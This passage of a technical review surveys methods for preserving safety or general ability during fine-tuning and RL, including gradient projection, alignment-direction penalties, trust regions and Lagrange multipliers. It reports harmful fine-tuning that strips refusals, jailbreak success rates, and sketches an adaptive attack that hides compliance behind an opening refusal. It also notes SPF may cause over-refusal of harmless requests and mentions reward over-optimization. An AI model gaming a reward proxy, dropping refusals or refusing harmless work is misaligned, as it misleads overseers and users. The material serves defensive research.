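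The guarantee covers only the file, not the behaviour of the updated model. A developer can delete the update and recover the released model bit for bit, which is valuable for audits. Liu and colleagues say they do not claim that the release's validation carries over to the updated model. In one sequence of updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 8.2 points after the first update, with every code unchanged, and by a total of 13.7 points by the sixth.

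They also tried to predict such drift from the size of the cells and an estimate of the curvature. When they moved the weights at random, the prediction was 16 to 383 times too low, and they do not treat it as a certificate.

Random changes within the cells did little damage. Even when they used the full width available, the perplexity of a 1.7-billion-weight model (the exponential of its average loss per token) rose from 11.3 to 12.9. But when Liu and colleagues took an update that had gone badly wrong during training and clipped it into the cells, the resulting model had a perplexity of 2.1 million. No proof, however tight, could certify good behaviour throughout a box that contains such a model, and a developer who tested only random points in the box would probably have judged it safe.

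## Experiments that project updates away from protected directions

The proofs cover much less than a whole language model, so the evidence on how projection affects one comes from experiments. Researchers train the same model with and without projection, then compare how often each version answers harmful requests and how well it does its tasks. Their methods come from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn tasks one after another without forgetting earlier ones.

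### From image classifiers to language models

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) keeps some training examples from each old task. At every step it computes the gradient of each old task's loss on those examples. If the proposed update would raise any of these losses, GEM replaces it with the nearest update that raises none of them to first order. Finding that update requires solving a quadratic program with one unknown per old task.

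Averaged GEM pools the stored examples into a single loss, so it computes only one gradient for them and doesn't have to solve a quadratic program. However, it protects individual tasks less. Suppose two old tasks have the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which average to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The update $(0.2, -0.3)$ lowers the average loss by 0.05, so Averaged GEM allows it, even though it raises the first task's loss by 0.2.

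Orthogonal Gradient Descent stores gradients, each recording how the network's output on an old example depends on the weights, and makes every later update perpendicular to all of them. Developers can then discard the old data, but each stored gradient takes as much memory as the weights themselves. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) needs far less memory. For each layer, it stores only the main directions of the inputs that old examples produced there, and it projects that layer's updates away from those directions.

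These methods began with small image classifiers that learned sequences of tasks built from datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-100, where they reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. In a language model, what needs preserving is less clearly defined than a list of old tasks. It may be general ability, which safety training can damage, or refusal of dangerous requests, which almost any further training can damage.

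### Protecting general ability from safety training

Sun and colleagues study the damage that safety training does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o-mini. Their method, Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), removes the directions of the average helpfulness and truthfulness gradients from each safety gradient. It estimates each average from 200 examples. They also ran GPM and the usual alternative of mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data.

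In the table below, higher scores are always better. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak methods, and WildChat measures the share of toxic requests that the model refuses. IFEval tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions.

| | Original model | Safety training | With general data | With GPM | With OGPSA |
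|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| WildChat | 16.0 | 64.2 | 26.6 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| SimpleQA | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 73.0 | 73.2 |

GPM recovered about two-thirds of the lost instruction-following but hardly any of the lost factual accuracy. OGPSA recovered most of both but lost 3 to 7 points on the two safety tests. Mixing in general data did worst on safety, though the comparison is a little unfair because the general examples are long and made up 84 per cent of all training tokens. A smaller share might have diluted the refusals less.

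Sun and colleagues also summarize ten benchmarks in one number, an average gain of 39.1 per cent for OGPSA against 33.9 for plain safety training. Averaging the relative changes from the original model in the published scores reproduces both figures, so benchmarks where that model scored low have a very large effect on the summary. On SimpleQA, OGPSA scores 3.6 against 0.8 for plain safety training, and this difference adds 8.5 points to OGPSA's average, more than its whole lead. Without SimpleQA, plain safety training would be ahead by 46.2 to 42.5, mainly because its refusals on WildChat quadrupled from a low base. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores, which support the more modest claim that OGPSA gives up a little safety for a useful amount of general ability.

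The trade-off was worse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest model tested. It was trained first on refusals and then with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Projection raised the IFEval score from 43.3 to 57.7, still well below the original 67.3, while refusals on WildChat fell from 59.4 to 45.8 per cent.

When the Qwen model was trained with DPO alone, projection improved all four safety scores, raising StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6. This is surprising because, to first order, removing part of a gradient cannot make the safety loss fall faster. The improvement presumably comes from how the training generalizes to new prompts, which the theory behind the method doesn't cover. Projection also reduced the success rate of an automated search for jailbreak prompts from 54 to 24 per cent.

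It is also unclear what the protected directions represent. After training on refusals, a truthfulness gradient alone restored the SimpleQA score to 3.7, while a helpfulness gradient alone restored it only to 1.2. But 200 school maths problems restored it to 3.4, although they contain no general knowledge questions. Perhaps safety training had made the model reluctant to give short, direct answers, and any reference data that rewards such answers protects against this. If so, the projection preserved a style of answering more than factual knowledge. Protecting a particular ability would therefore require testing for it directly, because the name of the reference dataset is a poor guide to what the projection protects.

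### Protecting refusals from task training

The reverse problem arises when a company lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, which can quickly remove the model's refusals. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful questions with answers, using five passes in batches of 64. After these roughly ten updates, the share of harmful test requests that the model answered had risen from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent. Harmless data did less damage, but training on database queries still raised the share to 28.5 per cent.

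Their method, Safety-Preserving Fine-tuning (SPF), computes two gradients at every step. One comes from a batch of the customer's data. The other comes from a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the model declines. If the inner product of the two gradients over all the weights is zero or positive, the task update should not weaken the refusal, and SPF leaves it alone. If it is negative, SPF takes the safety gradient of each weight matrix, finds its top $k$ left singular vectors and removes them from the task gradient $G$:

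$$G \leftarrow G - U_k U_k^\top G.$$

The columns of $U_k$ are directions in the layer's output. During one step, the update cannot move the output along them, whatever the input is. GPM instead keeps the whole output fixed, but only for inputs like those it has recorded.

About ten directions per weight matrix were enough for SPF. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each output direction removes 4,096 dimensions from the space of possible updates, so ten remove 40,960 of 16.8 million, or about a quarter of one per cent. OGPSA, by comparison, removes two dimensions from the entire model.

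With SPF, training on the harmful dataset raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered only from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. The share rose from 23.6 to 24.0 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 12.1 to 12.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas without SPF it exceeded 98 per cent in both models. SPF barely reduced useful learning, as Llama's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76.7 to 84.7 per cent with it and to 84.9 per cent without it.

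Zhang and colleagues then compared SPF with nine other defences on a mixture of maths and harmful data, again with Llama. Five of the results show the pattern:

| | Harmful requests answered | Maths accuracy | GPU-hours | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.4% | 84.9% | 1.26 | 0 |
| SafeTune, which mixes in safety data | 29.4% | 82.7% | 1.66 | 1,000 |
| Lisa, which alternates between task and safety data | 12.6% | 83.2% | 1.52 | 500 |
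| DeepAlign, which adds a safety loss several tokens deep | 1.5% | 83.6% | 1.98 | 256 |
| SPF | 0.0% | 84.7% | 1.61 | 1 |

SPF took 28 per cent more processor time than undefended training. With one extra example per 64 and ten directions per matrix, the number of operations would rise by only about 17 per cent, so the decompositions probably run less efficiently than ordinary training.

These are the best results of any projection method on refusals. After training on maths, Llama answered none of the harmful requests, and Mistral answered 1.8 per cent, against 23.6 before any fine-tuning. A constraint that only preserved refusals would have kept Mistral near 23.6. SPF's test for conflict removes updates that weaken refusal but keeps those that strengthen it, so over many steps even random noise in the task gradients pushes the model towards refusing. Zhang and colleagues regard this as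 a benefit, and it may be one, but it could also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which tests of maths and general knowledge would not detect.

The accompanying proof also has a gap, because it bounds the drift in the safety loss by assuming that projection removes the safety gradient completely. In Llama, the top ten directions contain only 85 per cent of the gradient's squared length. The remainder is 39 per cent as long as the full gradient, since $\sqrt{0.15} \approx 0.39$, and the task update can oppose it at first order. The proof that task learning hardly slows down treats the safety directions as random relative to the task gradient, although the method exists because the two tend to conflict. Both proofs also assume plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, whose rescaling can undo part of a projection. SPF therefore doesn't enforce a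 hard constraint on safety, and the evidence for it is the measured scores. These have small inconsistencies too, such as two values, 21.8 and 27.0 per cent, for the same unprotected Qwen model.

Zhang and colleagues report that the main gradient directions from a single safety example overlap strongly with those from a full batch, which helps explain how one example can stand in for safety in general. Three differently worded generic examples worked about as well as the batch, while an example about one kind of harm protected best against that kind. They also show that the safety gradient is concentrated in far fewer directions than the gradients for maths and code. In Llama, the top ten directions contain only 45 per cent of the gradient's squared length for maths and 35 per cent for code.

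This concentration may arise partly because refusals are short and similar to one another, whereas solutions to maths problems vary. A text of $T$ tokens also gives a weight matrix a gradient of rank at most $T$, whatever the text is about. The finding that a few directions describe the gradient of a refusal is solid, but it does not show that everything people mean by safety depends on those directions.

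### Keeping updates near the alignment direction

Some methods estimate the relevant directions from finished models instead of gradients. Many developers publish a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and an aligned version, trained further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Subtracting the base weights from the aligned weights gives an alignment direction. These methods keep updates close to this direction instead of away from it.

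Safe LoRA acts after training. In each layer where the adapter's update differs too much from the alignment direction, it replaces the update with its projection. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, object that such abrupt changes to individual layers disrupt what the adapter has learned. Their own method, Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning (AsFT), acts during training through a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big\|(I - C)\,\Delta W\big\|^2, \qquad C = d\,(d^\top d)^{-1} d^\top,$$

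where $d$ is the alignment direction and $\Delta W$ the adapter's total update so far. This is a soft constraint. A hard version would be useless if $d$ is a single vector, because the model could move only along one line.

In the default test, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, using 1,000 examples of which 10 per cent were harmful. Without a defence, the trained model gave unsafe answers to 17.6 per cent of malicious instructions, compared with 5.6 per cent with Safe LoRA and 4.0 per cent with AsFT. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3 per cent both without a defence and with AsFT, and 81.2 per cent with Safe LoRA. When 20 per cent of the data were harmful, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 46.8 per cent without a defence, 20.0 per cent with Safe LoRA and 6.0 per cent with AsFT. Safe LoRA did slightly better than AsFT at two of the other proportions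 of harmful data.

Safety was harder to preserve when models were trained on school maths. Unsafe answers fell from 56.0 per cent without a defence to 36.0 per cent with Safe LoRA and 14.4 per cent with AsFT, and the AsFT model also had the highest accuracy of the three. Across four models, the largest with 9 billion weights, unsafe answers averaged 7.6 per cent with AsFT, 12.2 per cent with Safe LoRA and 43.1 per cent without a defence. AsFT worked well with penalty strengths between 0.1 and 10, so it needs little tuning. Yang and colleagues give no running times.

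The results are good, but the explanation for them is doubtful. Yang and colleagues describe a narrow safety basin, in which a model can move far along the alignment direction but only a short way in a harmful direction before it becomes unsafe. Llama-2 could move 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one, and Gemma-2 67 times as far. But they obtained the harmful direction by training on harmful data, so one would expect movement along it to make the model unsafe quickly, and it does not represent every direction perpendicular to the alignment direction. Earlier work that they build on found that models stay safe after moderate movement in *random* directions, which are also almost perpendicular to the alignment direction.

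The AsFT paper also reports that harmful updates have a cosine similarity of only about 0.0006 with the alignment direction $d$. This is little evidence about harm, because nearly any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions. If $d$ is one vector, the part of such an update that AsFT penalizes differs in length from the whole update by less than one part in five million. The penalty is then practically the same as a penalty on the size of the update, and AsFT may work mostly by keeping the model close to where it started.

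A control with a plain penalty on the size of the update would settle this, but the published ablation penalizes only the part of the update along the alignment direction. That had little effect, as expected for such a small part. Lisa, one of the baselines, includes a term that keeps the weights near a reference point, and 16.8 per cent of its answers were unsafe in the default test. However, Lisa is a poor substitute for the control because it also switches between two datasets and has its own penalty strength.

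The methods therefore differ in almost every respect except their purpose:

| | Protects | Source of the directions | Acts on | Largest model | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGPSA | General ability | Gradients on 400 general examples | Gradient | 8 billion | 61% |
| SPF | Refusals | Gradient on one refusal | Gradient | 8 billion | 28% |
| Safe LoRA | Refusals | Aligned minus base weights | Finished adapter | 9 billion, in the AsFT comparison | None; one projection afterwards |
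| AsFT | Refusals | Aligned minus base weights | Loss, as a penalty | 9 billion | No figure reported |

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Projection is attractive only if the protected directions matter more for safety than for everything else the model has to learn. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) finds no sign of such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

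Researchers looked for a safety subspace in both the difference between aligned and base weights, which Safe LoRA and AsFT use, and the change produced by training a base model only on answers that humans had labelled safe. For every weight matrix, they took the top singular vectors of the change as a candidate subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers and projected the finished update onto the subspace.

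Harmful and maths updates had the same share of their squared length in the subspace, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of a harmful update. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random subspaces. Keeping only the part of a maths update that lay in the top directions preserved more of the gain in maths than keeping the part in random directions, and doing the same with a harmful update preserved more of the harm. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training along the top directions changes behaviour strongly.

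They also tried removal, which is closer to what a defence would do. This time they trained on 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers, then deleted the top directions, which were supposed to be the safety directions, from the finished update. This reduced maths accuracy faster than deleting random directions did, but reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

A comparison of the updates themselves supported the same conclusion. The updates from alignment and harmful training were not the most similar pair in any layer of any model, even though the two change safety in opposite directions and so might be expected to use the same part of weight space. The updates from harmful training had more in common with those from maths training. The pattern also held for a model that got its safety training through DPO.

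The published scores vary more between models than the conclusion suggests. Harmfulness is an average score from 1 to 5 assigned by GPT-4o-mini. In Llama-2-7B, harmful training raised it from 1.74 to 3.41. When only a quarter of the directions were kept, it rose to 2.34 with the top alignment directions and 1.91 with random ones, which is 36 and 10 per cent of the full increase. For maths training, the top and random directions kept 40 and 30 per cent of the gain. So in this model the top directions were much more important than random ones for harm, but only slightly more important for maths. In the smallest Qwen model, the top directions had about the same advantage for both, as Ponkshe and colleagues describe. The maths scores are given to only two decimals, which is too coarse to support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with harm and maths depending on partly separate directions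 in some models.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that ten directions per matrix suffice conflicts with these results less than it seems to, because the two papers mostly measure different things. SPF uses the gradient of one refusal at the current weights and recomputes it at every step. Ponkshe and colleagues use the total change between two finished models, hold the subspace fixed and project once, after training.

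A small example shows why the timing of the projection matters. Suppose a model with two weights is safe as long as they stay on the curve $y = x^2$. It starts at $(0, 0)$, where the protected direction is $(0, 1)$, and the task pushes $x$ towards 1. Ordinary training ends at $(1, 0)$, well off the curve. Removing the protected direction from this finished update changes nothing, because the update has no component along $(0, 1)$. A method that recomputes the direction at every small step would follow the curve to about $(1, 1)$, which is just as good for the task and still safe.

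Similarly, in the OGPSA experiments, when Sun and colleagues never refreshed the protected directions, those directions lost nearly all their protective effect on factual questions. A fixed subspace can therefore fail even when useful directions exist at every point in training.

The subspaces also differ in size. SPF removes ten directions out of about 4,096. The smallest subspace Ponkshe and colleagues tested contains one per cent of the directions, around 40, and the next smallest contains a quarter. In Llama-2, the top one per cent preserved only about 4 per cent of the increase in harmfulness. This rules out the idea that a few leading directions of the alignment change account for the damage, but it does not test the leading directions of the safety gradient.

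The papers disagree about whether projection can suppress harmful behaviour without a comparable loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues predict that this is unlikely. On the mixture of maths and harmful data, however, SPF reduced harmful answers from 97.4 per cent to zero and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.2 points. If others can repeat that result, the prediction is too broad. The result would still be compatible with the finding that safety has no subspace to itself, because SPF requires only that the task can be learned without the ten directions. A maths task can make heavy use of a direction and still have many substitutes for it.

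The objection is more serious for Safe LoRA and AsFT, because they take their directions from the same weight difference that Ponkshe and colleagues tested. The group remarks that constraining updates with this difference controls how much behaviour changes, but not whether the change is good or bad. This fits the suspicion that AsFT mainly limits the size of updates. An experiment could resolve most of the dispute by running SPF on the group's models and data, using ten random directions per matrix as a control and counting refusals of harmless requests.

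### Other prompts, longer runs and larger models

A result of zero harmful answers on HEx-PHI, the test behind SPF's figures, is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9 per cent, if the test's 330 harmful instructions are treated as independent samples. After the models were trained on database queries with SPF, the strongest automated jailbreak, which disguises harmful requests, still succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases on Llama, 25.8 per cent on Qwen and 33.6 per cent on Mistral. All three rates were lower than those for the original models, so the remaining weakness largely predated the training.

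None of these attacks targets the defence itself. A customer who knew how SPF works could write training answers that open with a polite refusal and then comply. The opening words would push the weights in the same direction as the protected refusal, so the test might well detect no conflict and allow the full update. The defence would need a safety example that covers the whole answer, and probably more than one.

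Most of the runs were short. Judging by the batch sizes and the amount of data, OGPSA's training on refusals took about 230 steps and its DPO stage about 80. AsFT's default run took 1,250. SPF had the longest run, with 20 passes through a set of database queries, or about 24,000 steps, and refusals held throughout. This is encouraging because the other defences in the comparison weakened steadily with more passes, but the run used only one narrow dataset. A commercial model goes through several stages of training with different data and objectives, and errors that stay small within one stage may add up across them.

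SPF's only example could also become less useful over a long run. Once the model gives the protected refusal with near certainty, the safety gradient becomes very small, and its leading directions reflect the slight uncertainty that remains about the wording. SPF ignores the gradient's size, so it would still protect those directions just as strictly. Replacing the example regularly would probably help and add little overhead.

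The largest model in any of these experiments has 9 billion weights, less than 1% as many as Mistral Large 4. Some of the overhead grows predictably with model size. SPF needs a second gradient as large as the model, and its decompositions need whole matrices, but sharding splits these between processors.

Projection can miss parts of a mixture-of-experts model because each token passes through only a small part of the network. SPF's safety example has about fifteen words. Any expert that processes none of them has a safety gradient of zero, so projection removes nothing from its update. A harmful request in another language or on another subject may pass through those experts. A developer would need enough varied safety examples to reach every expert, which would lose much of the efficiency of using just one.

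## Experiments that enforce limits with multipliers and trust regions

Projection protects old behaviour by forbidding certain weight changes. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning researchers instead limited how much one update could change a network's behaviour, regardless of which weights moved. In reinforcement learning, a network called the policy chooses actions and receives rewards, and the optimizer makes well-rewarded actions more likely. For a language model, each token is an action. The policy generates its own training data, so a bad update also makes the next batch of data worse.

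### Limiting the change in behaviour

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, measured the change with the KL divergence. If a policy chose action $a$ with probability $p(a)$ before the update and $q(a)$ after it, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

which is zero when nothing changes. They proved that the new policy's true reward is at least an estimate made from old data, minus a constant times the largest divergence in any situation the policy might face. The constant is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, meaning how much better or worse than average an action can be. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is almost 40,000 times $\epsilon$, and a penalty that strong would permit only minute steps.

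Their algorithm, TRPO, therefore uses a limit $\delta$ instead of the penalty. A separate limit for every situation would be impractical, so TRPO limits the average divergence over the situations in the sample. In their experiments, this worked about as well as limiting the maximum divergence.

To find the update $u$, TRPO approximates the reward by a linear function with gradient $g$ and the divergence by a quadratic one:

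$$\max_u\; g^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 u^\top F u \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher matrix. It has $d^2$ entries for $d$ weights, but the algorithm never builds it. It computes the product $Fv$ for a vector $v$ by taking the gradient of the average divergence, forming its inner product with $v$, and differentiating again. The conjugate gradient method then solves $Fx = g$ using only such products, usually in about ten iterations. *Lagrangian Duality in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this avoids computing or storing $F^{-1}$.

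Both approximations can be wrong, so the resulting step may break the real limit or fail to improve the estimated reward, as *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. TRPO ends with a line search, which shortens the step until the measured divergence is within the limit and the estimated reward improves. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions and gives one a probability of 1 per cent. With a limit of $\delta = 0.01$, the formula proposes a step that raises this probability to 4.0 per cent, and the true divergence is 0.017, two-thirds over the limit. Half the step raises the probability to 2.0 per cent, with a divergence of 0.003, which is within the limit.

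TRPO thus enforces a hard constraint on behaviour at every update, which few other methods in deep learning do. The constraint is narrow, though, because it limits only the average divergence across situations. An average of 0.01 permits a divergence of 1 in one per cent of situations if the rest don't change, and a divergence of 1 is enough to raise an action's probability from 50 to 96 per cent. Limiting each update also doesn't limit the total change over thousands of them.

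Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on networks with tens of thousands of weights. In a large model, every conjugate gradient round takes additional passes through the network, and TRPO stores about four extra vectors, each with one entry per weight. For Mistral Large 4, those vectors would take up 8.4 terabytes in 16-bit precision. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls TRPO highly inefficient because it has to solve a constrained problem in each update.

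### Adding limits on cost

A trust region slows change without distinguishing good changes from bad ones. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, added limits on what the policy does. Each event that the developer wants to avoid has a cost, and the expected total cost $J_C$ must not exceed $d_C$. Checking a proposed policy directly would require running it, so their method, CPO, predicts its cost from data that the current policy collected. With $b$ for the gradient of the cost, the linearized update solves

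$$\max_u\; g^\top u \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C + b^\top u \le d_C, \quad \tfrac12 u^\top F u \le \delta.$$

The dual problem has only one unknown multiplier for each limit, plus one for the trust region. Each cost limit requires an additional conjugate gradient solve to compute $F^{-1}b$.

The abstract promises guarantees of near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration. The guarantee, which applies to the update before linearization, is that the new policy's cost is at most

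$$d_C + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage in any situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If each action costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the guarantee is empty as soon as $\epsilon_C$ passes 0.07. Keeping the excess below 1 at $\epsilon_C = 0.1$ would take a trust region about 20,000 times smaller. Achiam and colleagues did derive an update that satisfies the limits exactly in theory, but they set it aside because its steps would be too small. Their experiments trained policies with thousands of weights to move simulated robots.

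The approximations can also let an update push the cost over the limit, and there may then be no step inside the trust region large enough to bring it back. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) avoids this by first taking a step to increase reward and then projecting the policy towards the permitted set. It reports results equal to or better than those of earlier methods, and finds that projection by KL divergence works better on some tasks and projection by ordinary distance on others.

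### What clipping does not guarantee

Most developers dropped the explicit limit. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) replaces it with a change to the objective that an ordinary optimizer can handle. Let $r$ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$ its estimated advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) maximizes the average over sampled actions of

$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

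where $\epsilon$ now sets the width of the clipping range, for example 0.2. A good action earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and a bad one earns nothing more once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as approximating a trust region without the overhead of second-order methods such as TRPO.

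Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio further past the edge of the clipping range, which is much weaker than enforcing a limit. At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect and nothing in the objective bounds the size of that step. If the developer takes only one step per batch, clipping never has an effect. On later steps, an action whose ratio has passed the edge in the rewarded direction contributes no gradient to pull the ratio back. Gradients from other actions, which share the same weights, and momentum from earlier steps can push the ratio further out.

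Ratios inside the range don't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. If a good action's probability rises from 90 to 99.9 per cent, its ratio is 1.11, well within the range, but the divergence is 0.37, which is 37 times the limit in the TRPO example. The alternative action's probability has fallen from 10 to 0.1 per cent. The objective has no term for that action if the batch doesn't contain it, and clipping sets its gradient to zero if the batch contains it with a negative advantage.

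PPO reduced the computation that trust regions require by dropping the divergence check that TRPO performs before accepting each update. That was still a sensible choice for someone who wants stable learning and can discard a failed run. Anyone who needs the check has to measure the divergence separately and shorten or reject updates that exceed the limit.

### Controllers on robots and small networks

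Lagrange multiplier methods are even simpler than CPO, which needs a time-consuming line search. Stooke and colleagues cite a comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. They then tested their own controller, which adds proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier, with PPO.

The robots have to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each contact with a hazard adds to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps. The limits on average cost per episode were 25 for a simple point robot, 50 for a car and between 50 and 200 for a four-legged robot with 12 joints. The policy had two layers of 512 units followed by a recurrent layer, so it probably had two or three million weights. Roughly 13 episodes ended in each batch of about 13,000 steps, so the controller worked from a small sample.

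Unconstrained PPO far exceeded every cost limit. With plain multiplier ascent, costs in most environments oscillated or overshot the limit and settled slowly. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation, and for the hardest robot it did so at all four cost limits tested. It also reduced the total violation over training in all four environments, for almost the whole useful range of multiplier step sizes. Without the proportional term, a fast multiplier could still suppress the oscillation, but it swung so sharply between giving almost no weight to the reward and almost none to the cost that the robot learned less. A derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's rise towards the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

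Stooke and colleagues report violations as curves and running totals, so there is no final violation rate to compare with other methods. The agents started from random weights and broke the limits early in training. This is reasonable in a simulator, but it means the results are more useful as evidence about recovering from violations than about avoiding them.

Sohrabi and colleagues published final constraint violations for νPI. Their simplest task separated two kinds of iris with a straight boundary, with one constraint per flower. Several multiplier update rules gave perfect classification, but only νPI brought the violation to zero, and only with a proportional gain of at least 1.

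In their fairness task, Sohrabi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 100 units to predict a binary label from census data. Each of ten groups, defined by race and gender, had to receive positive predictions at the same rate as the whole population. The largest gap was 20 per cent without constraints and about 1.7 per cent with multipliers, whether they were updated by plain ascent or νPI. Training accuracy was higher with νPI (92.4 against 89 per cent). Neither method reached the required zero gap, even though both updated the multipliers from the whole training set. Sohrabi and colleagues suspect this is because the constraint gradients of different small batches point in different directions. If this is the cause, a better rule for updating the multipliers will not close the remaining gap.

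Their largest network was a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. In each constrained layer, at most 30 per cent of the weights could stay active. The table gives each layer's distance from that limit in percentage points, where a positive number is a violation:

| Multiplier update | Sparsest layer | Densest layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | −27.8 | −5.2 | 84.1% |
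| Momentum of 0.3 | −26.3 | −2.3 | 82.5% |
| Ascent with dual restarts | 0.0 | +1.2 | 85.3% |
| νPI | −1.7 | +0.1 | 86.2% |

Plain ascent satisfied every limit but left one layer with about 2 per cent of its weights. νPI used almost exactly the permitted capacity and gained two points of accuracy, but with a violation of 0.1 points. In a separate test with one limit for the whole network, raising the proportional gain reduced the overshoot into the permitted region, and raising it far enough left the final network in violation.

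### Fixed penalties against multipliers

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on a much smaller problem. A linear model with three parameters had to separate 400 points into two classes while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values (zero and 19 from 0.0001 to 100), first as a fixed penalty coefficient and then as the multiplier's step size.

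No penalty coefficient came within one point of the 70 per cent target. The 14 smallest coefficients violated the constraint, and the largest of these reached only 54 per cent. The next coefficient reached 75 per cent, and the rest overshot the target by more. The multiplier method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes. It missed with the five smallest because the multiplier grew too slowly or, with a step size of zero, did not grow. The multiplier method's accuracy at the target was 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the nearest penalty coefficient that satisfied the constraint.

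The multiplier settled at 1.83, between two neighbouring values on the penalty grid, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a working coefficient. Their result is that the multiplier is easier to tune, because its step size only has to be right to within a few orders of magnitude, whereas the penalty coefficient has to be nearly exact. But training used all 400 points at every step, so the experiment did not test the multiplier under noise.

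Ramirez and colleagues used seven runs to search for a penalty that would make a network half sparse. The network had about 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. They write that overshooting to 25 per cent density hurt performance, but training accuracy was 99.97 per cent there and between 99.96 and 100 per cent at every other density they tried. The search is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because on this easy task making the network sparser than the target barely affected training accuracy.

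### Multipliers in language-model alignment

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make language models helpful and harmless. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to increase the predicted reward. A KL penalty keeps the language model close to a reference version, usually its starting point.

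Safe RLHF, a method published in 2024, scores helpfulness and harm separately. Its second scorer, the cost model, gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most zero, but Safe RLHF instead limits the average cost over prompts and sampled answers, using a multiplier that adjusts during PPO training. Over three rounds with a 7-billion-weight model, the share of harmful answers fell from about half to under 3 per cent. This is a large improvement, but a limit on the average can still be met when some answers are harmful. For example, one answer with a cost of 3 and three answers with a cost of −1 have an average cost of zero.

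Constrained RLHF uses multipliers to address a different problem, reward over-optimization. A reward model is only a proxy for quality, and beyond some score the answers get worse while the score keeps rising. The method estimates that turning point for each component of the reward and uses a bounded multiplier to hold the component near it. The experiments trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on dialogue. Locating the turning points requires some trusted measure of quality, and a developer with plenty of trusted measurements would have less need for the reward model.

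Training the model and the multiplier together brings back the oscillation problem, and one-shot dualization avoids it for exactly that reason, along with the expense of repeated updates. Suppose a model may produce any distribution of answers. For reward $r$, cost $c$, a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ and a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the best distribution is known in closed form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

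Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves a convex function of $\lambda$ alone. One can estimate this function from answers the reference model has already written, find the best $\lambda$, and train the large model once with that value fixed.

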